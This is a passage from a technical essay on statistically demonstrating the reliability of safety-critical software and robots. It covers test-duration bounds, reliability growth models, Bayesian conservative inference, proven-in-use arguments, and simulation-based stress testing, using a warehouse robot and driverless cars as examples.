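The row for one failure applies only if the maker leaves the design unchanged. If the maker replaces a worn bearing with an identical one, the count can continue. If the maker corrects a design error in the software, the design has changed and the row no longer applies. A maker can hardly leave such an error in place after its robot has injured someone.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that the failure record before the repair contains no information about how good the repair was. His cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free running since the last repair. Under this rule, if a robot injures someone after 2.9 million hours and then receives a software fix, none of those hours count as evidence for the repaired software.

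A test record in which every failure was fixed differs from one with no failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours, after which engineers fixed all ten faults. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but the second will probably fail again in its next 10,000 hours because of faults nobody has found yet.

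Software updates raise the same difficulty even when nothing has gone wrong. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update to a driverless car may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates might come every week. With weekly updates, the warehouse fleet would never collect more than 14,000 hours on one version. A week without injurious failures would support an upper bound of about one such failure per 4,700 hours, more than 200 times the target rate.

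### A million years of testing

Aviation targets are a thousand times stricter than the warehouse robot's. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a first failure depends on how many copies run at once:

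| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Test programmes for such expensive systems rarely have more than ten copies to test. The test times are also minimums, since one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the required level would take three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

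Butler and Finelli model software as receiving a stream of inputs and producing a correct or incorrect output for each. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the chance of any incorrect output in that time below 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

They class rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour as "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ as moderate. The warehouse robot's target falls in the moderate range.

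### Reliability growth models

Developers usually find faults, fix them and test again, so they have a history of versions that fail less and less often. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that history and extends it to the latest version. If engineers could trust the curve, they could claim a low failure rate without testing the final version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implies that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

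For the six programs, the expected wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. It was shortest for a program whose failure rate fell by a factor of 37 with each repair, and longest for one whose rate fell by slightly less than half. With growth models, engineers can avoid the long test of the final version, but they still have to find the last important fault, which causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows. The wait was between 19 and 66 years even for a slower system with one input a minute, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and tests run at a thousand times normal speed.

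These calculations assume that the trend holds all the way down, which may be optimistic. In Littlewood's figures from the debugging of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold.

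Data on large IBM systems help to explain the slowdown. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and programmers remove them. About a third of the faults in the IBM data would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these barely lowers the failure rate, but a program with a hundred of them would fail about once in 50 years, or 438,000 hours. If each such failure in a warehouse robot injured someone, those faults alone would make its injury rate more than twice the target.

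Growth models have a more modest use in planning tests. Zhao and colleagues fitted several of them to 51 months of road tests by the driverless-car company Waymo, looking at how often human drivers had to take over. They compared each model's forecasts with what happened next and used the errors to correct later forecasts, rather than trusting any single model. They consider the method valuable for planning, but warn against treating fewer takeovers as proof of greater safety, because a driver who has come to trust the car may fail to take over when necessary.

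### Redundant programs

Another way to arrive at a very low failure rate is to multiply moderate ones. Suppose three teams write three programs for the same task, and a voting device accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, then two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². Testing can measure each program's rate, and the combined rate is calculated from those measurements.

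The weak point is the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood, designers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke.

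Engineers cannot feasibly test whether the programs fail independently, either. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Even if they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would most likely show no coincident failure. A robot maker who multiplies the failure probability of the walking software by that of the emergency stop also assumes independence, which is a poor assumption if both rely on the same camera.

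### Confidence before deployment

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back at their 1993 article. It examined long tests, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even in combination these methods often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. Littlewood and Strigini thought society should then either do without such systems or openly accept limited confidence in them, perhaps with a less demanding target at first.

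Littlewood repeats one result from that article. After t₀ hours without a failure, engineers who began with no opinion about the failure rate can give the system only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. The general formula is

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After the ten-prototype trial of 36,500 hours, the warehouse fleet would run another 36,500 hours in 18 days. Its chance of a full year without an injury would be 36,500 / 766,500, or about 5%. That estimate is too low if the maker has good reasons, from the design or from earlier models, to expect a safe robot. In that case, the confidence comes mostly from those reasons, and the maker has to defend them separately.

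Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini found their main conclusion still valid. Faster computers allowed far larger simulated tests, but much of the doubt was now about whether the simulator and the program that judges the results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

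In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Littlewood questioned how Airbus had turned a required 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight into a claimed fact. Strigini also acknowledges that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. That record shows that engineers can build very reliable systems, but it accumulated over many years of flying, so regulators did not have it when they had to approve the first aircraft.

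### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to bring the 95% upper bound on their death rate down to that level. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known test fleet at the time, would need about 12.5 years to do this, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

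A clean record of that length would support only the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths ((1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96), because the relative error falls with the square root of the count. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. If they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

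Less serious events require far fewer miles of testing. The police and other authorities recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and bounding the injury rate at that level takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, about two months for the 100 cars. Showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would still take 161 million miles. Similarly, a warehouse robot's maker will learn how often the robot falls long before learning how often it hurts someone. To estimate injuries from falls, the maker also needs to know what share of falls injure a person, and it will have few cases from which to estimate that share.

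The human crash rate used for comparison is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as exactly known, which lowers the required mileage, although many crashes go unreported and the US death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Koopman adds that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to choose a favorable comparison, such as comparing their cars' record on easy roads with an average that includes dangerous ones.

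### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations all require a constant failure rate, independent trials, test conditions that match those of use, and observers who recognise every failure. Each of these assumptions can be false for robots, usually in ways that make the robots look safer than they are.

**Constant rate.** Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that resets to zero after reaching 65,535, causing an error. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on the next leap day. Neither failure could be predicted from the program's failure-free record.

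Many short runs do not replace a few long ones. If no robot fails, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on the failure rate for 100 robots that each run 30,000 hours as for 30,000 robots that each run 100 hours. Only the first test would show what happens when gears wear, sensors drift or the software's memory slowly fills up.

**Independent trials.** Suppose the maker sets up 30 warehouse layouts and sends the robot through each of them 100 times, with no hazardous failure in 3,000 runs. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.1% per run. But the floor, lighting and shelves barely change within a layout, so a robot that got through once will probably get through again. Let q be the probability that a repeat differs enough from the run before it to be a fresh trial, and assume that otherwise it has the same result. The first run in each layout counts in full and each of the other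 99 counts as q of a trial:

effective trials = 30 × (1 + 99q)

If q is 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as only 327 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.9%. If the repeats are exact copies, q is zero, the runs count as only 30, and the bound is almost 10%. If the 3,000 runs were instead spread over 300 layouts, ten in each, with q still at 0.1, they would count as 570. Testing a new situation therefore provides more evidence than repeating an old one, although it costs more to set up.

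Engineers seldom know q. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considers independence reasonable where demands on a system are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, but he still calls independence a postulate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when an assessor doubts it. In some of their scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because a long series of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another.

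**Representative conditions.** The robot described earlier, which falls once in 10,000 hours on dry floors and once in 100 hours on wet ones, has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 dry hours without a fall. That result would give an upper bound of one fall per 1,000 hours, but the robot would fall ten times as often on a loading dock that is always wet.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs in use must be identical, not just similar, to the mix in the test. They point out that some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. Records of normal operation will not include that combination. If it occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will occasionally fail there, however long it has run without failure elsewhere.

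Engineers may not even know which conditions matter. A developer had tried to avoid making a program depend on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A warehouse robot could similarly depend on a wireless network or a particular kind of lighting that was present in every test.

The usual bound of 3/T, for a record with no hazardous failures in T hours, assumes that observers notice every such failure. If they notice only some, the bound is 3/T divided by the share they notice, so noticing half doubles it to 6/T. Robot makers often keep people away from early trials, so a robot may swing a box through an empty space without anyone recording a hazardous failure. The maker has to define hazardous behaviour before the trial and then search the recordings for it.

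Daniels and Tudor conclude from examples like the counter and the leap day that statistical models of software failure are usually too optimistic. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that much of the danger is real, and criticise developers who simply put their operating hours into the formula. They discuss a client with some 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, and reject the argument based on those hours because each run from start-up to shutdown contains a sequence of inputs that will almost never recur. Unlike Daniels and Tudor, they think engineers can check the assumptions for some kinds of software. For instance, restarting a program before every use would fix the counter problem, but not the leap-day problem, because the date comes from outside the program.

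### Modest targets and rare demands

Statistical testing works best for a function that acts only on demand and then returns to a known starting state. Reactor protection software, for example, shuts the reactor down if temperatures or pressures go out of range. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 requires 4,600 failure-free demands, and the same confidence in one in 10,000 requires 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, but experts who assessed all the evidence settled on the weaker claim of one in 1,000, partly because the tests did not reproduce the mix of demands the reactor would make.

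Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that the reliability of many small programs in machines can be quantified by testing. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a million uses takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. His test system ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would finish in under eight minutes. If a safety monitor should act on only a few million combinations of inputs, engineers can test every one. They would still have to consider the harm from false alarms, and they need an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

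Even a rough estimate of a program's failure probability can help a designer set priorities. Ashmore considers a system that fails if a mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup with a probability of 10⁻². Analysts who assign the program an absurdly low probability, such as 10⁻³¹, will spend their effort on the mechanical part. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, and failures are independent, the program and backup both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴, which is ten times that of the mechanical part failing. An estimate accurate to a factor of ten would be enough to correct the priorities.

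Butler and Finelli also concede that a system needs much less testing if it rarely receives inputs. If every test takes a tenth of a second, their aviation target requires 1.14 million years of testing for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for a system with one input a month. They do not find this very encouraging, since systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and designers cannot choose to give a flight controller fewer inputs. A robot's walking software has the same problem, because it adjusts the legs many times a second and its next input depends on what it has just done. Ashmore accepts that testing such software for the necessary 4.61 million hours is barely plausible.

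Some whole robots have reliability targets modest enough for direct testing. Zhao and colleagues mention robots that inspect offshore rigs, for which a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires 3,000 miles without a failure, which a few machines could cover in a season. Such a limit may be reasonable on a rig with few people, but would not be in a crowded warehouse.

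In the warehouse, the emergency stop is the best candidate for statistical testing. A run of 3,000 stops without a failure is enough to show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. At two minutes per stop, that takes 100 hours. The stops have to vary in speed, posture, load and floor, or most will be nearly identical. They also have to match the situations in which the walking software will make a stop necessary. Zhao and colleagues point out that the success of a safety system depends on the demands the learned software creates. A stop that works reliably from a steady walk may fail during a stumble, so an update that makes stumbles more common can raise the stop's failure rate even if the stop itself hasn't changed.

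## Carrying earlier evidence over to a new version or place

The maker of the warehouse robot knows something about it before the first trial. Engineers have tested its joints until they broke and run the robot in simulation, the maker may have sold an earlier model, and this month's software may differ only slightly from last month's. The classical bound of 3/n doesn't include this knowledge, so 3,000 failure-free trials give the same bound whether the robot was designed carefully or carelessly. Bayesian inference can include it, but the result may then depend more on how engineers express that knowledge than on the tests.

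### Why the prior matters when failures are few

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of the failure probability. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to values that make the test results likely and less to the others. The results outweigh the prior if the tests produce many failures. Tests without any failures rule out high failure probabilities but hardly distinguish between low ones, so the answer then depends largely on the prior.

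Suppose the robot completes 1,000 scenarios without a failure, and three assessors, each using a prior that looks neutral, calculate the probability that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The first uses a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and gets 63%. The second uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice with more weight near 0 and 1, and gets 84%. The third gives equal weight to each tenfold range between one in a million and 1, and gets 97%. If the robot had instead failed 50 times in 60,000 scenarios, the three answers would lie between 89% and 92%.

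Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete prior usually contains more than the assessor knows, because people choose its shape for mathematical convenience. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with that part.

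In the simplest case, the assessor states only one belief, that with probability θ the robot's failure probability is at most ε, the developers' goal. The safety case must show that the failure probability is at most p, a less strict bound. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's belief, and the assessor has to find the one that gives the lowest confidence in this bound after n failure-free scenarios.

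A robot with failure probability x completes n scenarios without failing with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The least favourable prior makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for good robots and as likely as possible for bad ones. It therefore puts all of θ at ε, the worst value in the good range, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the best value that still breaks the claim. It puts nothing between ε and p, since probability there would count in the claim's favour. Bayes' theorem then gives

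worst-case confidence in p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, n is 1.558 / 0.0009005, or about 1,730 scenarios, compared with about 3,000 for the classical method. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because only the Bayesian 95% is a probability about the robot itself.

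| Prior belief θ that the goal is met | Failure-free scenarios for 95% confidence in p |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In their earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues used the same goal and bound for robots that inspect offshore rigs. If the assessor's prior belief is below about 56%, the conservative method needs more tests than the classical one. At 95%, it needs none, because the assessor already believed the conclusion. No amount of testing can support a bound stricter than ε, since the stated belief allows for every good robot being exactly at ε.

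Tests add even less confidence when the target is strict. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker is 80% confident that the robot has at most one injurious failure in ten million hours, and wants to be 95% confident that it meets the target of at most one in a million hours. The maker would need 1.73 million hours without an injurious failure, which would take the full fleet 2.4 years. The affordable trial of 36,500 hours would raise its confidence in meeting the target from 80% to only 80.5%.

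Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. After 100 clean scenarios in the example with θ = 0.8, the prior behind the formula implies an average failure probability of about 1 in 3,700, but another prior equally consistent with the assessor's belief implies about 1 in 1,060. An assessor who wants a cautious average has to search again, this time for the prior that makes the average worst.

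### What could justify the prior belief

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction of them turned out to meet their goal after long use. The assessor should then lower that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Simulation and verification of the design can add support. The researchers see the best prospects in a simple safety function outside the learned software, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by established methods.

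When there is little historical data, θ comes from expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes formal ways to obtain it, such as asking experts how much various failures would surprise them. Analysts of American nuclear plants have used such methods to estimate quantities they could not measure. These methods let others inspect the judgement, but they don't produce a single correct θ. If 70% and 90% are both defensible, the assessor should report the result for each.

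Destructive tests can justify only part of θ, because the belief covers failures from every cause and breaking joints provides no evidence about the robot's decisions. Suppose the maker has broken enough joints to be 99% confident that mechanical failures take up less than half of ε, but is only 60% confident that bad decisions take up less than the other half. If it does not know how the two doubts are related, it can guarantee only 59% confidence (99% + 60% − 100%) that the whole robot's failure rate is below ε. With that θ, the earlier example still needs about 2,870 clean scenarios. Breaking more joints until the maker is 99.9% confident about mechanical failures would raise θ to only 59.9%.

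The maker also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a set of trials helped persuade the experts that θ is 80%, the maker cannot include those trials in n.

### Road testing

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question of how many miles driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They assumed a design goal a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior belief that the cars met this goal, reaching 95% confidence required 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior belief, it required 476 million.

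The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the 90% belief, which is a bold belief about a car that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

After a single death, the method requires many more miles. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the cars would then need 3.88 billion miles, against 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. This is because the good cars are now almost perfect under the least favourable prior. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. A death is nearly impossible for cars at that floor, so one death is strong evidence against the cars being good. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles. Statistics on hardware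 failures, which inform the choice of floor, can therefore change the required mileage by more than a billion miles.

### Correlated tests

The formula also assumes that each scenario is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao found that this assumption can make a Bayesian assessment of a nuclear plant's protection system extremely optimistic. Their method lets the assessor state a degree of doubt about the assumption, and their follow-up paper extends the method to tests with some failures. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability of a failure directly after another failure. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures come in clusters.

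In one of their examples, software completes 100,000 tests without failing, and the developers' goal is one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns clustering a probability of just 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1.

A rough calculation shows how such a small doubt can matter. Software that exactly meets the goal has a 36.8% chance of passing all of 100,000 independent tests. Software that fails 10% of the time, but whose failures cluster so perfectly that a test series either fails throughout or succeeds throughout, has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the series. Suppose the assessor started with 80% belief in the first kind and 0.35% in the second. After a clean record, the weights are 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.294 and 0.0035 × 0.9 = 0.00315. The clustered kind now has slightly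 more than 1% of the total, which is too much to support a 99% claim.

More clean tests eventually lower confidence, because the chance that the good software passes them all keeps shrinking while the chance for the clustered software stays at 90%. One isolated failure would rule out perfect clustering, so a record with a few failures can support more confidence than one with none. Confidence also stops falling if the assessor has grounds to believe the software may contain no faults. Salako and Zhao consider that possible for simple reactor protection software, but not for driving software that depends on machine learning.

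Few engineers would expect perfect clustering, but a test floor where the lighting never changes, or a checking program that misses a certain kind of failure, would produce a similar record. The maker can address this doubt by varying the test scenarios and by planting known failures to see whether the checking program catches them.

### A new version or a new place

When the software or the surroundings change, engineers usually count all of the old record or discard it. Zhao and colleagues propose a method between these two, in which the assessor states a probability φ that the new situation, B, is no worse than the old one, A. The same mathematics applies to a new software version and a new city.

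They took the 69 million miles that sufficed for A in the road-testing example and asked how many more B would need. If φ is 100%, B needs none. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed from scratch. This happens because the assessor was 90% confident that A met its design goal, but claimed only that B was probably no worse than A. An assessor with separate reasons to trust B's design should state them.

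In the model, the mileage B needs first falls as A's clean record lengthens, then rises again. A very long clean record in A is most likely if A is almost perfect. But the better A is, the more easily B can be worse than A and still have a clean record so far, so the small doubt 1 − φ matters more.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists several grounds for believing that B is no worse than A. Engineers may have removed known defects, built B by a better method, or added an independent safety monitor. If the monitor works as intended, B can fail only in situations where A would have failed. Each ground leaves some doubt, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults, and additions meant to improve safety occasionally reduce it. The historical frequency of such mishaps gives an estimate of 1 − φ.

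Stress tests can also justify carrying evidence over. Suppose the maker tests its robot on a floor that is wet half of the time, although the warehouse floor is wet only 1% of the time. The robot described earlier, which falls far more often on wet floors than on dry ones, would fall about once in 200 hours during the test and once in 5,000 hours in the warehouse. A test without falls is therefore a cautious guide to the robot's safety in the warehouse. This argument works only if the risk on each kind of floor stays the same and only the mix changes. Heating electronics to 85°C does not meet this condition, because it changes how the parts fail rather than how often they meet ordinary conditions. The maker also has to know which situations are hard for the robot, and for a learned controller these may not be the ones people find hard.

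In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculated how much old evidence is equivalent to a given amount of new evidence. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in the cold months and 9% in the warm ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the warm months are no worse. As in the earlier example, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and the required bound is 0.001.

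In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions raise confidence as much as about 120 in the new ones. Further old scenarios add less and less. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, confidence levels off near 90% however many old ones are added, because winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The figure of 120 is probably only approximate. With no old evidence, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a confidence of 84.4% after the 200 new scenarios, whereas the simple formula gives 82.7% for the same beliefs.

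Their example keeps the car and its software fixed, and they leave software updates to later work. Updates are the harder case, because a robot maker can measure the share of wet days at a new warehouse in advance, but retraining can change a robot's behaviour in situations very different from the ones it was meant to improve. Small doubts about each update also accumulate. If each weekly update has a 99% chance of being no worse than the last version, and the updates are independent, there is a 59% chance that none of a year's 52 updates made the robot worse.

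### Missing detail in the records

Records of past operation often contain less detail than an assessor would like. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's next movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed danger). Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind.

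Whether the log records the kind of error makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure it can change the amount of further evidence needed by a factor of about a thousand. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs on no more than about one decision in nine billion. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions and one error. If the log does not record the kind of error, roughly ten billion further correct decisions are needed to restore 95% confidence. If the log does record it, and the assessor has evidence that neither kind can be rarer than a certain minimum, about ten trillion are needed.

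If the assessor knows the kind of error but has no such minimum, no amount of further operation is enough. The stated belief covers only the total error rate, so it allows for good monitors whose only errors are false alarms. Under the least favourable prior, all good monitors are of this kind, so a single missed danger rules them all out.

The less detailed log therefore gives the more optimistic result, even though the assessor used a conservative method both times. An assessor who does not know the kinds of failure can still be cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible combination and reporting the lowest confidence. Better records are preferable, and according to Salako and Muhammad, engineers can in principle log every decision with the software version, sensor inputs and operating conditions, but this may not always be practical.

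If the monitor stops a robot and nothing bad happens, even complete logs may not show whether the stop prevented an injury or was unnecessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the stop, usually by simulation, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for such errors, and they apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

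### "Proven in use"

Several safety standards let a manufacturer rely on a component's service record in place of some evidence about how it was developed. According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), IEC 61508 considers an element proven in use if dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough that every safety function using it reaches its required integrity level. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the maximum incident rates that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, allows. For the most critical functions, the limit is one incident in a billion hours.

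Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a railway standard's much milder recommendation of a million hours of operation and two years' experience for the two highest integrity levels. A million hours without a failure support only an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is thirty times the limit for SIL 3, the less strict of the two levels. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from other evidence.

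Engineers have long used the records of older machines to assess new mechanical ones, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, but software makes this harder. Schäbe and Braband defend the practice for software under certain conditions. If a program contains many faults that each rarely cause a failure, and varied outside events trigger them independently, a theorem shows that the failures together occur at a nearly constant rate. The usual statistics then apply, much as they do to random hardware failures. The surroundings must also be typical and not change significantly, the users must record every failure and all operating time, and the units must be alike. A program with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component.

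Two of their cases show how these conditions can fail to hold. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that it had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first incident, which they count as 50,000 hours. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would have required 300,000 hours. One of the faults had been there from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. People who work beside a robot may similarly become quicker and bolder over time, creating situations that were absent from its early record.

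The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 after its designers reused a navigation system from Ariane 4. Ariane 4 flew 116 missions, and Schäbe and Braband assume that the software worked without error in all of them. Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, so a number became too large for the software to convert, and both the main and the backup computer crashed. The designers had reduced their testing because of the earlier record. At about an hour per mission, that record was far too short to support any integrity level, and it came from a different flight path.

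Daniels and Tudor draw a stricter conclusion from such cases. They doubt that most software has the same chance of success on every run, so they generally distrust such statistics. Even where that assumption holds, they want the count to restart with every new software version, and they require the same hardware and an identical mix of operating conditions. The aviation software standard DO-178C partly supports them by warning against treating a software level as a failure rate. They also object to industry pressure to accept software that was not developed to a safety standard on the strength of a long service history alone.

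Salako and colleagues find IEC 61508's requirement that earlier evidence come from an identical system under identical conditions too "Draconian". They accept that a small change can ruin reliability, but they think this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it is most wasteful where targets are so strict that direct evidence is never enough.

The two sides disagree less about changes than about the statistics. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception where someone can justify why a change does not invalidate the old data, and φ quantifies that justification. But Salako and colleagues' calculation still assumes a constant failure probability within each version, which Daniels and Tudor doubt for most software. Where that assumption is reasonable, the case for reusing earlier evidence seems good after a measured change in the mix of floors, or after adding an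 extra stop that works independently of the main controller. The case is weak for a retrained controller, unless the maker has strong evidence that the new version behaves at least as well across the whole range of conditions.

Strict rules can also discourage makers from correcting weaknesses in learned components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that a proven-in-use claim requires exactly the same program and processor, along with a history of perhaps a year or more. A maker who retrains the controller to correct a weakness can no longer use its earlier history to support such a claim.

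Gradual release may help. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose starting with limited operation and expanding it as safe experience accumulates. The warehouse maker in the earlier example is 80% confident of at most one injurious failure in ten million hours. After 36,500 hours without an injury, the worst-case chance of another 36,500 without one is about 94%, compared with 50% for someone who began with no opinion. But the first 36,500 hours have no earlier record to support them. In the worst case consistent with the maker's belief, the chance of an injury during those hours is 20%, and the people working beside the first robots bear that risk.

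## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator lets the maker put the warehouse robot through millions of encounters without exposing anyone to it. Engineers use these runs to find failures for programmers to fix and to estimate how often failures would occur. The two tasks need different methods. A search may find a hundred ways for the robot to hit someone without showing whether such collisions would happen once a day or once a century. Checking the robot against a target of one injury per million hours requires an estimate of how often they would happen.

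Developers of driverless cars have many ways to simulate crashes, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists several. Some programs adjust the details of a scenario until the cars collide. Others steer a model of ordinary traffic towards dangerous outcomes, or use a large language model to generate the paths of the colliding cars. According to the paper, reliable evaluation depends on realistic driving behaviour and a realistic mix of scenes. A crash that requires absurd driving is of little use to a programmer, and engineers cannot estimate how often even a realistic crash would happen unless they know how likely its contributing conditions are.

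### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the likeliest way in which a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the likeliest paths to a near mid-air collision. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

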